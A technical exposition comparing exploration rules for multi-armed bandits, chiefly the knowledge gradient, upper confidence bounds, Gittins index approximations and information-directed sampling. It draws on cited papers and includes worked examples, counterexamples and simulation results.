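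## Valuing a single further observation: the knowledge gradient beside the confidence bound

The simplest optimistic Gittins index assumes that one pull reveals an arm's true average. One can instead model the next reward with its actual noise and assume that the player learns nothing after it. The value of information then has a short formula, the knowledge gradient, which the player can use directly as the bonus. It accounts for the noise, the horizon and the other arms, but it is sometimes far too small, because several observations together can be worth much more than the sum of their separate values.

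### The value of one noisy reward

Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, credit the idea to Gupta and Miescke, who proposed it in 1996 for experimenters who test several alternatives and then choose one. Suppose the player's belief about the average of arm $x$ is normal with mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and each reward carries normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_W$. After a pull, Bayes' rule moves the mean towards the reward by a fraction $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_W^2)$ of the distance between them. Before the pull, the player expects the reward to vary around $\mu_x$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_W^2}$. The product of the two is the typical change in the estimate from one pull:

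$$\tilde\sigma_x=\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_W^2}}.$$

Without noise this equals $\sigma_x$, and it falls towards zero as the noise grows.

Let $\delta_x$ be the distance between $\mu_x$ and the highest mean among the other arms. If arm $x$ is behind, a reward from it affects the player's later choices only if it raises the estimate by more than $\delta_x$, and the gain per later round is the excess. Averaging over all possible rewards gives the knowledge gradient,

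$$\nu_x=\tilde\sigma_x\,[\varphi(z)-z(1-\Phi(z))],\qquad z=\delta_x/\tilde\sigma_x.$$

This is the earlier formula for the value of perfect information with $\tilde\sigma_x$ in place of $\sigma_x$.

Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier turned it into a rule for bandit problems in a 2012 paper, *The knowledge gradient algorithm for a general class of online learning problems*. Suppose $m$ rounds remain after the present one, and the present pull is the player's last chance to learn. The player expects to earn $\mu_x$ now. In each later round, the player will pull whichever arm then has the highest mean, and expects to earn today's highest mean plus $\nu_x$. Today's highest mean is the same whichever arm the player pulls now, so the best choice is the arm with the largest value of

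$$\mu_x+m\,\nu_x.$$

With discounting, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $m$. The player repeats the calculation every round, so in practice learning does continue.

Reyes and Powell (2020), in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation*, write the Gittins index, a UCB score and the knowledge gradient in a common notation. The table compares their bonuses and also includes a margin of $k$ posterior standard deviations. Here $t$ is the number of rounds played and $n_x$ is the number of pulls of arm $x$.

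| Rule | Bonus | Effect of more noise | Role of time | Role of other arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB from pull counts | $4\sigma_W\sqrt{\ln t/n_x}$ | larger bonus | grows with rounds played | none |
| Posterior margin | $k\sigma_x$ | none, for a given $\sigma_x$ | none if $k$ is fixed | none |
| Gittins index | no simple formula | smaller bonus, for a given $\sigma_x$ | grows with the discount factor | none |
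| Knowledge gradient | $m\nu_x$ | smaller bonus, for a given $\sigma_x$ | grows with rounds remaining | smaller bonus if the gap is wide |

The knowledge gradient does not give an index policy, because its score for one arm depends on the means of the others. Its bonus shrinks as the budget runs out, a property Reyes and Powell like. They say they know of no other formal learning policy that has it, though the finite-horizon Gittins index does.

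### The two arms again, with noise

In the running example, arm A is known to give 0.5 on average, and arm B's average is estimated at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each reward from B also has noise with a standard deviation of 1, one pull typically moves the estimate of B by only $0.04/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.039, while the gap between the arms is 0.1. For B's estimate to overtake A, that pull would have to return more than 3.0, which has a probability of about 0.5 per cent. The knowledge gradient is therefore only 0.000067 per later round, compared with 0.040 for perfect information. Pulling B instead of A gives up 0.1 in expected reward, so it is worthwhile only if at least about 1,485 rounds remain.

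Suppose instead that the player commits to a block of $k$ pulls and then plays whichever arm looks better from then on. The formula for $\nu_x$ still applies, with the noise variance divided by $k$.

| Pulls of B in the block | Typical change in the estimate | Value per later round | Cost of the block | Later rounds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.00007 | 0.1 | 1,485 |
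| 2 | 0.054 | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 283 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.0044 | 0.5 | 115 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.0101 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 25 | 0.141 | 0.0200 | 2.5 | 125 |
| 100 | 0.179 | 0.0322 | 10.0 | 310 |

Twenty-five pulls cost 25 times as much as one but are worth about 300 times as much. A player who could stop partway through a block after poor results would do even better.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, the knowledge gradient gives B a score of 0.467 and A a score of 0.5, so the player pulls A. The player learns nothing from this and has one fewer round left, so B's score falls and the player never tries B. Yet pulling B 25 times, then playing the better-looking arm for the remaining 975 rounds, would raise the expected total reward by about 17.

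### Increasing returns to observation

Information about B has value only if it changes the player's choice. One reward almost never moves B's estimate enough to change it. Ten rewards typically move the estimate by slightly more than the gap, so B becomes fairly likely to overtake the other arm. In a block of pulls, each of the first five adds more value than the one before it, and each later pull adds less. If the two means were equal, any increase in B's estimate would change the choice, and returns would diminish from the start. The first pull would then be worth 0.016 per later round, over 200 times as much as with a gap of 0.1.

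Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the effect to a 1984 economics paper by Radner and Stiglitz and shows that it depends on how one measures the amount of information. Under one natural measure, returns to information always diminish. In a bandit problem, however, each observation uses up a pull, so the relevant measure is the number of pulls.

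A further observation can also become more valuable as results come in. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove that for any independent normal beliefs and any amount of noise, some sequence of results makes a further observation of some arm worth more than it was at the start. If B's first reward is 1.4, about one standard deviation above its mean, the estimate rises to 0.44 and the next pull is worth 12 times as much as the first.

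In *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, Frazier and Powell (2010) point out that when many alternatives look identical and the budget is fixed, it is often better to ignore some of them than to test them all equally. Spreading the tests evenly may leave every alternative with too few observations to be of much value. Frazier and Powell also prove that returns diminish once each alternative has enough measurements.

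Reyes and Powell recommend a repair from the same 2010 paper. For each arm, the player finds the number of repetitions $k$ that gives the highest average value per pull, and uses that average in place of the knowledge gradient. The player still makes only one pull before recalculating. For arm B the best $k$ is 10, which gives an average of 0.0010 per pull, 15 times the knowledge gradient. The number of later rounds needed falls from 1,485 to 99. Reyes and Powell add that increasing returns are almost guaranteed when an experiment can only succeed or fail. They compare judging by one such result to rating a baseball hitter after one at-bat.

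### Why a confidence bound keeps exploring

When one arm's reward is known, the knowledge gradient is equivalent to an upper confidence bound. The player pulls B when its mean plus $k\tilde\sigma_B$ exceeds A's reward, which is the earlier rule for perfect information with $\tilde\sigma_B$ in place of $\sigma_B$. The multiplier $k$ is still 2.44 for 1,000 later rounds.

For arm B with 1,000 later rounds, the knowledge gradient gives a margin of 0.10. Lattimore's approximation to the finite-horizon Gittins index gives 0.36, a confidence bound of two posterior standard deviations gives 0.40, and assuming that one pull reveals everything gives 0.49. The confidence bound is much closer to the approximate Gittins index here than the knowledge gradient is, although no part of the bound measures the value of a pull.

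The relative difference grows with the amount of data. Starting from a flat prior, with a noise standard deviation of 1, the posterior standard deviation after $n$ pulls is $1/\sqrt n$. One more pull typically shifts the posterior mean by about $1/\sqrt{n(n+1)}$, or nearly $1/n$. After 100 pulls these are 0.1 and 0.01. A confidence margin reflects all the remaining uncertainty, however many pulls it would take to remove it, while the knowledge gradient reflects only what the next pull can remove.

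Suppose a million rounds remain, for which $k$ is 4.12, and an arm's average stays 0.1 below the known arm's. The knowledge gradient player stops pulling it after about 41 pulls. Lai and Robbins's lower bound for rules with reliably low regret implies about 2,760 pulls of an arm that is worse by 0.1. An arm that is better by 0.1 will look worse by at least 0.1 after 41 pulls about 10 per cent of the time. The player then abandons it for good and loses 0.1 in every remaining round.

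A confidence bound can cause the opposite error. If B's estimate stays at 0.4, a player who uses a margin of two standard deviations pulls B about 375 times, giving up 37.5 in reward, before B's upper bound falls to 0.5.

### An arm the player never tries

When rewards can take only a few values, the knowledge gradient can be exactly zero for an arm well worth trying. Suppose one arm pays 1 with known probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The other pays 1 with probability 3/4 if it is good and 1/4 if it is bad, and the player believes it is good with probability $p_0$.

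One success multiplies the odds that the arm is good by three. If $p_0$ is at most 1/4, the arm is then at most as likely to be good as bad, so its expected reward is at most 1/2. A failure lowers its expected reward. No single result can therefore make the uncertain arm the better choice, and its knowledge gradient is zero. The player pulls the known arm, learns nothing and faces the same decision in the next round. With probability $p_0$ the uncertain arm is good and would have paid 1/4 more per round, so the expected regret over $T$ rounds is $(p_0/4)T$, which grows linearly with $T$.

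With $p_0=0.2$, two successes would be enough to justify adopting the uncertain arm, because they raise its expected reward from 0.35 to 0.60. Suppose the player tries the arm, tries it again only if it succeeds, and adopts it after two successes. This plan initially loses 0.16 in expected reward and then gains 0.016 per later round, so it is worthwhile if at least 11 rounds remain after the trials. The first success is valuable because it makes a second trial worth making, which a one-step calculation leaves out. Information-directed sampling does try the arm, because even one result changes the probability that it is the better one. UCB1 also tries it, because an arm's bonus keeps rising while it is not played.

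Wang and Powell remark that the knowledge gradient has never had regret bounds of the kind that made UCB algorithms famous. This example rules out a general guarantee of logarithmic regret for the online rule.

### What the leader might lose

Under the knowledge gradient, learning about the arm that currently looks best also has value, because if its estimate falls below the runner-up's, the player switches and avoids a loss. For normal beliefs, the formula is the same as for any other arm, since an estimate is as likely to fall by a given amount as to rise by it.

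An upper confidence bound also gives the leader a bonus, but for the chance that it is better than it looks. With normal beliefs this hardly matters, because the bonus grows with the standard deviation and so reflects the downside too. With skewed beliefs it may not. Suppose the leader's average is 0.55 with probability 0.9 and 0.05 with probability 0.1, and another arm is known to give 0.4. Perfect information about the leader is worth 0.1 × 0.35, or 0.035 per later round. If the bad value were −0.45 instead, the leader would still have the higher mean, but the information would be worth 0.085. In both cases, no upper confidence bound based on these beliefs could exceed 0.55. Ignoring the downside is often harmless, because a player who pulls the leader for its reward will find out anyway if it is bad. It can matter when the player must choose between the leader and a challenger with a similar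 score.

### Dominated arms

One-step valuation can also badly misjudge the leading arm. Edwards and colleagues call an arm dominated if another arm has both a higher mean and less data behind it. The other arm offers a higher expected immediate reward and more to learn, and the Gittins index policy never chooses the dominated one. They prove that if rewards have a minimum, the knowledge gradient policy sometimes chooses a dominated arm.

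For example, suppose two arms each pay 1 or 0 and have uniform priors. Arm 1 has failed once and arm 2 has failed twice, so their means are 1/3 and 1/4. Another failure would lower arm 1's mean to 1/4, level with arm 2, and a success would extend its lead. Neither result gives the player a reason to switch, so the knowledge gradient of arm 1 is zero. A success for arm 2 would raise its mean to 2/5, which is 1/15 above arm 1's. The probability of that success is 1/4, so the knowledge gradient of arm 2 is 1/60. If more than five rounds remain after this one, the player chooses arm 2, although it has the lower mean and has been tried more often.

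If arm 2 then succeeds, one failure can no longer put it behind arm 1. Its knowledge gradient is therefore zero, and if there are more than two later rounds, the player switches back to arm 1. An optimal player stays with an arm after a success. UCB1 would choose arm 1 at the start, since both arms have an average of 0 and arm 1 has fewer pulls.

Edwards and colleagues propose three repairs:

- NKG forbids dominated choices and otherwise follows the knowledge gradient.
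- PKG values the leader by its chance of rising by more than its lead, instead of its chance of falling that far. In the example this gives arm 1 a value of 1/36, which is more than arm 2's 1/60.
- KGI scores each arm separately. It keeps the tax from the definition of the Gittins index, but lets the player revise the decision only once, after the first pull.

Because of its restriction, KGI never exceeds the Gittins index. For an untried arm with a uniform prior, KGI gives a bonus of 0.136 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.151 at $\gamma=0.95$, while the exact Gittins bonuses are 0.203 and 0.261. KGI stays below 2/3, the mean after one success, however close $\gamma$ is to 1.

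In simulations with 160,000 runs per problem, the repairs made little difference for ten arms with uniform priors, because some arm usually had a mean above one half and the player chose it over any dominated arm. The repairs mattered when success was rare. With $\gamma=0.98$ and priors that favoured low success rates, the knowledge gradient did worse than pulling the arm with the highest mean. Edwards and colleagues point out that low success rates are common in advertising, where a success is a response from a customer. For exponentially distributed rewards, PKG beat NKG and KGI did best.

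### Tests against Gittins approximations and tuned bounds

The early evidence for the online rule came from normally distributed rewards, with which the rule never chooses a dominated arm. According to Edwards and colleagues, Ryzhov and colleagues reported in 2012 that over 50 rounds the rule outperformed a range of others, including an approximation to the Gittins index by Chick and Gans. That approximation was designed for an endless game with discounting, so Ryzhov and colleagues tuned its discount factor to suit the fixed horizon.

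Edwards and colleagues argue that this was a weak benchmark. In their tests with ten normal arms and $\gamma=0.9$, the Chick and Gans approximation lost more than 38 per cent of the optimal reward when observations were very precise. They also tested Brezzi and Lai's older approximation, adapting it to a fixed horizon by setting $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equal to the number of later rounds. With a noise variance of 1 and up to 400 rounds, it earned nearly the same reward as the knowledge gradient, slightly less over short horizons and slightly more over long ones. This fits the calculations above, since looking only one step ahead loses more reward as the horizon grows.

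The knowledge gradient's performance also depended on the amount of noise. It did well when observations were precise, because one reward then settles most of the uncertainty. It did relatively badly at moderate noise, when the noise variance was roughly one to ten times the prior variance. When noise was extreme, learning took so long that a player lost little by not exploring at all.

*Optimal Learning*, a page on Warren Powell's website, compares the knowledge gradient with interval estimation, a confidence bound that adds a fixed multiple of the posterior standard deviation to the mean. With a multiple of zero, interval estimation did much worse than the knowledge gradient, but with the best multiple, about 1.7, it did better. This surprised Powell because the arms in the test were correlated, and only the knowledge gradient took account of the correlations when choosing. Powell's explanation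 is that the player still used the correlations to update beliefs, so tuning the multiple captured their effect indirectly. Similarly, Edwards and colleagues found that, for discounted rewards, a knowledge gradient that ignored correlations when choosing, but not when updating, clearly outperformed the full version.

Powell still prefers the knowledge gradient for expensive experiments with small budgets, largely because it has no parameter to tune. Finding the best multiple for the confidence bound took 10,000 simulations for each value tried, which Powell considers impossible in practice. This argument is strongest when simulation is slow or the prior is doubtful. But a player who trusts the prior enough to compute a knowledge gradient can also tune a confidence bound on arms simulated from that prior, without running any real experiments. A multiple chosen this way already reflects the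 horizon and the noise, because the player selects it for the rewards it earns under those conditions.

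## Actions that teach about other actions: where optimism misses the value of information

An agent that follows upper confidence bounds never chooses an arm it already knows to be inferior, however the width of the bounds is tuned. This does no harm when the arms are independent, because pulling an inferior arm gives no information about the others. When the arms are related, pulling an inferior arm may be the quickest way to find the best one, and so can be the most valuable action available.

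### One pull that identifies the best action

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives an example with $K$ candidate actions, numbered 1 to $K$, and an extra action, numbered 0. One candidate, $\theta$, gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other candidates give none. Each candidate is initially equally likely to be the good one. Action 0 gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, which is never more than 1/2, so the agent knows that action 0 is not the best. But this reward is different for each value of $\theta$. If it is 1/74, for instance, candidate 37 is the good one.

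Let $K=100$. The upper bound of an untried candidate is 1, and action 0's is at most 1/2. An optimistic agent therefore tries the candidates one by one, and each failure rules out only one of them. On average it tries 49.5 wrong candidates and loses 1 on each, so its expected regret is 49.5. An agent that starts with action 0 has an expected regret of 0.97 in the first round and none after that. Thompson sampling never tries action 0 either, because it has zero probability of being the best action.

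Comparing the value of information shows that action 0 is the right first pull. Before that pull, the highest expected reward of any action is 0.026. After pulling action 0, it is 1, so the observation is worth 0.974 in every later round. Trying one candidate instead is worth at most 0.01 per later round.

Action 0 has an expected reward of 0.026, while each candidate has an expected reward of only 0.01, so even an agent that ignored the future would choose action 0 first and solve the problem in one pull. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) describes a condition, self-identifiability, under which such an agent needs no deliberate exploration. A problem meets this condition if the exact average reward of any inferior action, together with the problem's known structure, is enough to show that the action is inferior. Russo and Van Roy's example meets it because any action that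 pays less than 1 cannot be the best.

### Searching by halves

In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, an unknown list has $d$ entries, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. An action selects a set of entries, and the reward is their average. The best action selects only the entry that is 1.

Testing a set of $s$ entries yields a reward of at most $1/s$, so an optimistic agent tests only single entries and may need up to $d$ trials. Testing half of the remaining entries each time finds the right one in $\log_2 d$ rounds. For $d=128$, testing single entries produces 63.5 failures on average, each with a loss of 1, while halving takes seven rounds and loses about 6.0 in total.

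Halving also doesn't lower the expected reward in the current round. If $n$ entries remain possible, a set of $s$ of them contains the right one with probability $s/n$ and then yields a reward of $1/s$, so the expected reward is $1/n$ for every $s$. Yet an upper confidence bound ranks smaller sets higher, even though halving would give the agent more information.

A recommendation system can have the same problem. Suppose it shows a customer $m$ products at a time, and the customer belongs to one of $n$ types. The best display for a customer of known type contains only products for that type. An optimistic system therefore fills each display with products for a single type and may need about $n$ displays to find the customer's type. If customers reliably pick a product of their own type when they see one, a system that shows products for $m$ different types at a time needs only about $n/m$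 displays.

An agent that looks only one step ahead can still miss the better search. Russo and Van Roy modify the list problem by adding a safe action with a reward of 1/2. When many entries remain, testing half of them cannot raise the best expected reward above 1/2, so that test has a knowledge gradient of zero. Testing a single entry has a knowledge gradient of $1/(2n)$ because it might find the right one immediately. With a long horizon, the knowledge gradient agent therefore tests single entries too. It would see the value of halving only if it accounted for how halving makes later tests more effective.

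### Only actions that might be best

In all these examples, the optimistic agent passes over useful actions for the same reason. It scores each action by the highest reward that action could have in any world that is plausible given the data. Suppose action $a$ has the highest score, which it gets in world $w$. No other action can have a higher reward than $a$ in $w$, because that action would then have a higher score than $a$. An optimistic agent therefore only chooses actions that are best in at least one plausible world.

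This restriction is often an advantage. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026) recommends optimism because it limits exploration to places where, given the uncertainty, there could be a better solution. Lattimore proved that with two independent arms, even the Bayes-optimal policy never picks an arm that looks poor on an optimistic estimate. The argument for the restriction fails when pulling one arm gives information about another.

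### A counterexample with three arms

The revealing action is an artificial case, but the same failure occurs in one of the simplest models with related arms. In a linear bandit, each arm is a known vector $x$ with average reward $\langle x,\theta\rangle$, where the unknown vector $\theta$ is the same for all arms. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) prove in *The End of Optimism?* that no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling achieves the lowest possible regret in this model over long horizons, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it.

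Their counterexample has three arms and two unknown numbers, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, whose true values are 1 and 0. Rewards have normal noise with variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The coefficient 16 below corresponds to one particular width of the confidence bounds.

| Arm | Average reward | True value | Loss per pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm | $\theta_1$ | 1 | 0 |
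| Informative arm | $\theta_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Near rival | $(1-\varepsilon)\theta_1+16\varepsilon\theta_2$ | $1-\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The near rival would be the best arm if $\theta_2$ were slightly above 1/16. An agent with reliably low regret must therefore gather enough evidence to rule that out. If $\theta_2$ were 1/16 instead of 0, the average of the informative arm would change by 1/16 and that of the near rival by only $\varepsilon$. The best arm gives no evidence about $\theta_2$. With $N_2$ pulls of the informative arm and $N_3$ of the near rival, the requirement over $n$ rounds is, for large $n$,

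$$\frac{N_2}{256}+\varepsilon^2N_3\ \ge\ 2\ln n.$$

An agent can meet this requirement with $512\ln n$ pulls of the informative arm, each adding 1 to its regret. If it uses only the near rival, it needs $(2/\varepsilon^2)\ln n$ pulls, each adding $\varepsilon$, for a total regret of $(2/\varepsilon)\ln n$. The informative arm gives less regret when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/256.

An optimistic agent stops pulling the informative arm too early. As long as confidence bounds of the matching width hold, the arm's upper bound after $N_2$ pulls is at most $2\sqrt{2\ln n/N_2}$, which falls below 1 after about $8\ln n$ pulls. The best arm's upper bound is at least 1, so the agent doesn't choose the informative arm again. By then it has established that $\theta_2 < 1$, but it needs to know that $\theta_2 < 1/16$.

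The agent must get the remaining evidence from the near rival, which takes about $(1.97/\varepsilon^2)\ln n$ pulls. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the agent's regret is at least about $19{,}700\ln n$, compared with $512\ln n$ for the best allocation. This ratio of about 38 grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because after on the order of $\ln n$ pulls, a sample from the posterior almost never makes the informative arm look best.

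### What Lattimore and Szepesvári offer instead

For a general linear bandit with a finite number of arms, Lattimore and Szepesvári find the lowest achievable regret by solving an optimisation problem. Let $w(x)$ be the number of pulls of arm $x$ divided by $\ln n$, and $\Delta_x$ its gap to the best arm. The problem is to

$$\text{minimise }\sum_x w(x)\Delta_x\quad\text{subject to}\quad x^\top H(w)^{-1}x\le\frac{\Delta_x^2}{2}\ \text{ for every inferior arm},\qquad H(w)=\sum_x w(x)\,xx^\top.$$

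The left side of the constraint is proportional to the variance of the estimate for arm $x$. The agent has to estimate each suboptimal arm accurately enough to tell that it is inferior, and it looks for the set of pulls that does this with the least regret. For independent arms, the solution gives Lai and Robbins's lower bound.

Their algorithm applies this solution in three phases:

- In the warm-up, the agent picks $d$ arms from which it can express every other arm as a combination with weights between −1 and 1. It pulls each of them $\sqrt{\ln n}$ times, rounded up.
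- It then solves the optimisation problem using the estimated gaps and pulls the arms in the resulting proportions.
- If its estimates later move too far from those of the warm-up, it discards all the data and plays a UCB algorithm for the remaining rounds.

They prove that this algorithm attains the lowest possible regret in the limit, but they call it "extraordinarily naive". In a game of a million rounds, the warm-up pulls each chosen arm four times.

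The counterexample matters only over very long horizons. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, an agent that pulled the near rival in every one of a million rounds would lose 100 in total, while the asymptotically optimal allocation would lose about 7,070 on the informative arm. The asymptotic theory requires the agent to distinguish the two leading arms however little the distinction is worth, whereas a value of information calculation would weigh the loss from exploring against the small gain per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that both optimism and Thompson sampling are close to optimal in the worst case.

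### When the feedback arrives anyway

Optimism can also lead an agent to explore when exploration has no value. In an example from Cohen and Treetanthiploet's *Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2026), one arm has an unknown average reward and the other a known reward. The agent observes the uncertain arm's reward in every round, even when it pulls the other arm, so it should always pull the arm with the higher expected reward.

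The observation may still be very valuable, but the agent gets it with either action, so it gives no reason to prefer one. An agent that uses a confidence bound still gives up reward to get it. With a margin of two standard deviations and the noisy arm B from the earlier example, the agent would again lose 37.5 in reward if B's estimate stayed at 0.4, but here it would learn nothing extra.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet conclude that optimism is best understood as a preference for gaining information, and that uncertainty itself has no value. More uncertain arms are also more informative when arms are independent and the agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulls. Their algorithm adds a learning premium to each arm's expected reward. The premium depends on how much an observation from that arm is likely to change the agent's beliefs about all the arms, and it approximates the knowledge gradient.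 The agent then chooses an arm at random, giving higher probabilities to arms with higher totals.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy propose to measure what an action teaches about which action is best. Let $A^*$ be the best action, which the agent does not know. The entropy of $A^*$,

$$H(A^*)=-\sum_a P(A^*=a)\ln P(A^*=a),$$

is zero if the agent is certain and $\ln K$ if $K$ actions are equally likely to be the best. The information gain $g_t(a)$ of action $a$ in round $t$ is the expected reduction in this entropy from observing the result. Let $\Delta_t(a)$ be the expected regret of the action in that round. Information-directed sampling chooses a probability distribution $\pi$ over actions that minimises the information ratio

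$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta_t(\pi)$ and $g_t(\pi)$ are averages under $\pi$. The agent accepts a large loss in the current round only if it expects to learn a lot about the best action. It never needs to mix more than two actions, but it does sometimes need to mix. Any deterministic rule that depends only on current beliefs has regret proportional to the number of rounds for some priors, even with one known and one uncertain arm.

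In the example with 100 candidates, action 0 has an expected regret of 0.974 and an information gain of $\ln 100$, or 4.6, so its ratio of squared expected regret to information gain is 0.21. A candidate has an expected regret of 0.99 and an information gain of 0.056, so its ratio is 17.5. Information-directed sampling therefore chooses action 0 in the first round. It also searches the list by halves, with or without the safe action. When the agent gets the same feedback whatever it does, all actions have the same information gain, so it chooses the one with the lowest expected regret.

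The regret bound follows from the definition in two steps. In each round the expected regret equals $\sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum over $T$ rounds to the square root of $\sum_t\Psi_t$ times $\sum_t g_t$. The total information gain cannot exceed the initial entropy of $A^*$. If $\bar\Psi$ is the average expected information ratio, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\sqrt{\bar\Psi\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

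Here the expectation also averages over the prior. For rewards within a range of 1, Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio is at most half the number of actions, at most $d/2$ in a linear bandit with $d$ dimensions, and at most 1/2 when every action reveals the rewards of all the others. With 100 actions that are equally likely to be the best and 1,000 rounds, regret is therefore at most 480 in general, 107 in a linear bandit with five dimensions, and 48 when every action reveals all the rewards. These limits also apply to Thompson sampling, so they do not explain why information-directed sampling can do much better than Thompson sampling.

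### Simulations against upper confidence bounds

Russo and Van Roy compared the rules on problems where UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling were already known to do well. Two tests had ten independent arms and 1,000 rounds, and the third was a linear bandit with 30 actions in five dimensions. For normal rewards, they replaced the information gain with a simpler measure, the variance of an action's expected reward across the possibilities for which action is best.

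| Rule | Mean regret, rewards of 1 or 0 | Mean regret, normal rewards | Mean regret, linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Knowledge gradient | 51.0 | 65.5 | 33.2 |
| UCB with bounds from theory | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| UCB with tuned bounds | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |

The bounds from theory are far too wide in all three tests. For normal rewards and for the linear bandit, tuning removes the whole disadvantage. The linear result is more surprising because observing one action there also gives information about the others. In this test, Russo and Van Roy drew the actions' features at random, so informative actions were not systematically bad, unlike in the constructed examples.

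Information-directed sampling also had more very bad runs than some other algorithms. In the worst 5% of runs with normally distributed rewards, its regret exceeded 158, compared with 117 for Bayes-UCB and 112 for the tuned bound. It is slower, too. With ten arms and rewards of 1 or 0, each decision took about 0.011 seconds, nearly 90 times as long as with Bayes-UCB. With 70 arms, it took more than 1,000 times as long.

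Cohen and Treetanthiploet object that the information ratio doesn't depend on the number of rounds left, so an agent may still give up reward in the last round for information it cannot use. The loss was small in Russo and Van Roy's test with normal rewards. Over ten rounds the regret was 9.8, compared with 9.2 for the knowledge gradient, which takes the horizon into account. Over 2,000 rounds the regret was 68.4, compared with 80.0 for the knowledge gradient. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, extend the method to discounted rewards with a modified measure of information and a parameter that adjusts the agent's behaviour.

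### Information that is not worth having

Information gain is easier to work with than the value of information, but it is a different quantity. Russo and Van Roy show what can happen when an agent seeks information about everything it does not know. A shop can display any selection of its $n$ products. The customer picks their favourite from the display, and the shop's reward is that product's value to the customer. The customer's favourite of all $n$ products is worth 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, but the shop does not know the order. The best policy is always to display every product, which requires no learning.

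Suppose the shop instead maximises the expected reward plus $\lambda$ times the information gain about the customer's whole ranking. In the first round it displays everything and learns which product is the favourite. Displaying everything again would teach it nothing. If it leaves the favourite out, it learns which product comes second, gaining $\ln(n-1)$ of information, but the reward falls to 1/2. With 100 products and $\lambda=0.2$, this information adds 0.92 to the shop's score, more than the 0.5 of reward it loses, so the shop leaves the favourite out. Yet the information can never improve a later display. Information-directed sampling avoids this mistake because the best action is certain from the start, so its entropy is already zero.

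Measuring information about the best decision excludes irrelevant facts but ignores how much is at stake. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) distinguishes information gain from the value of information for an agent that makes observations and then takes one final decision. If the decision is a probability forecast $q$ and the loss is $-\ln q(Z)$ when the outcome is $Z$, the value of one more observation equals its information gain. The best forecast under this log loss states the agent's true probabilities, and its expected loss is the entropy of $Z$, so any reduction in entropy reduces expected loss by the same amount.

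Most decisions have a different loss, such as simple regret, which is the difference in reward between the best choice and the final one. Tuisov proves that information gain can then rank observations arbitrarily badly. For example, suppose an agent must guess two independent bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second is 1 with probability 0.1. The loss from guessing the second bit wrong is 100 times the loss from guessing the first wrong, and the loss from guessing both wrong is 1.

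| Observation | Information gain (bits) | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the first bit | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Reveals the second bit | 0.47 | 0.099 |

An agent that maximises information gain would look at the first bit and get one twentieth of the available value. This fraction can be made arbitrarily small by making the first bit even less important. The information gained is already about the optimal decision, so choosing a better target would not correct the ranking.

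There is a guarantee in the other direction. If the loss lies between 0 and $L_{\max}$ and depends on the world only through $Z$, and $I$ is the information gain about $Z$ in natural units, the value of one observation is at most

$$L_{\max}\sqrt{I/2}.$$

An observation with an information gain of 0.0002 can therefore reduce the expected loss by no more than 1 per cent of its maximum. A small information gain means that the agent's probabilities usually change little, and the lowest achievable expected loss then changes little too. An agent can safely dismiss an observation with a low information gain, but a high gain does not show that the observation is worth making. The condition on $Z$ requires it to include the sizes of the gaps as well as the identity of the best arm, because knowing which arm is best does not usually determine how much worse the others are.

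Information gain and the knowledge gradient both look only one observation ahead, which is a separate weakness. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) considers a chain of two special actions, in which the first leads to the second, which identifies the best arm. The first action gives no immediate information about the best arm, so an agent that maximises immediate information gain ignores it.

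### Structured problems that suit optimism

An optimistic agent can do well even when arms are related. *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) gives the best regret bound for UCB algorithms in linear bandits as order $d\sqrt T\log^{3/2}T$, which matches the lower bounds except for logarithmic factors. If the actions fill a ball, for example, every action on its surface is best for some value of $\theta$, so considering only actions that might be best excludes very little useful information. Russo and Van Roy also consider UCB algorithms extremely effective when rewards vary smoothly over a continuous range of actions.

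A good worst-case bound still leaves room for improvement. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling often does better than optimism in practice, even though the theory behind optimism is stronger. Hamidi and Bayati's rule, Sieved-Greedy, discards actions with relatively little uncertainty, then chooses the remaining action with the highest estimate. It keeps the worst-case guarantee and outperformed both an optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling in their simulations.

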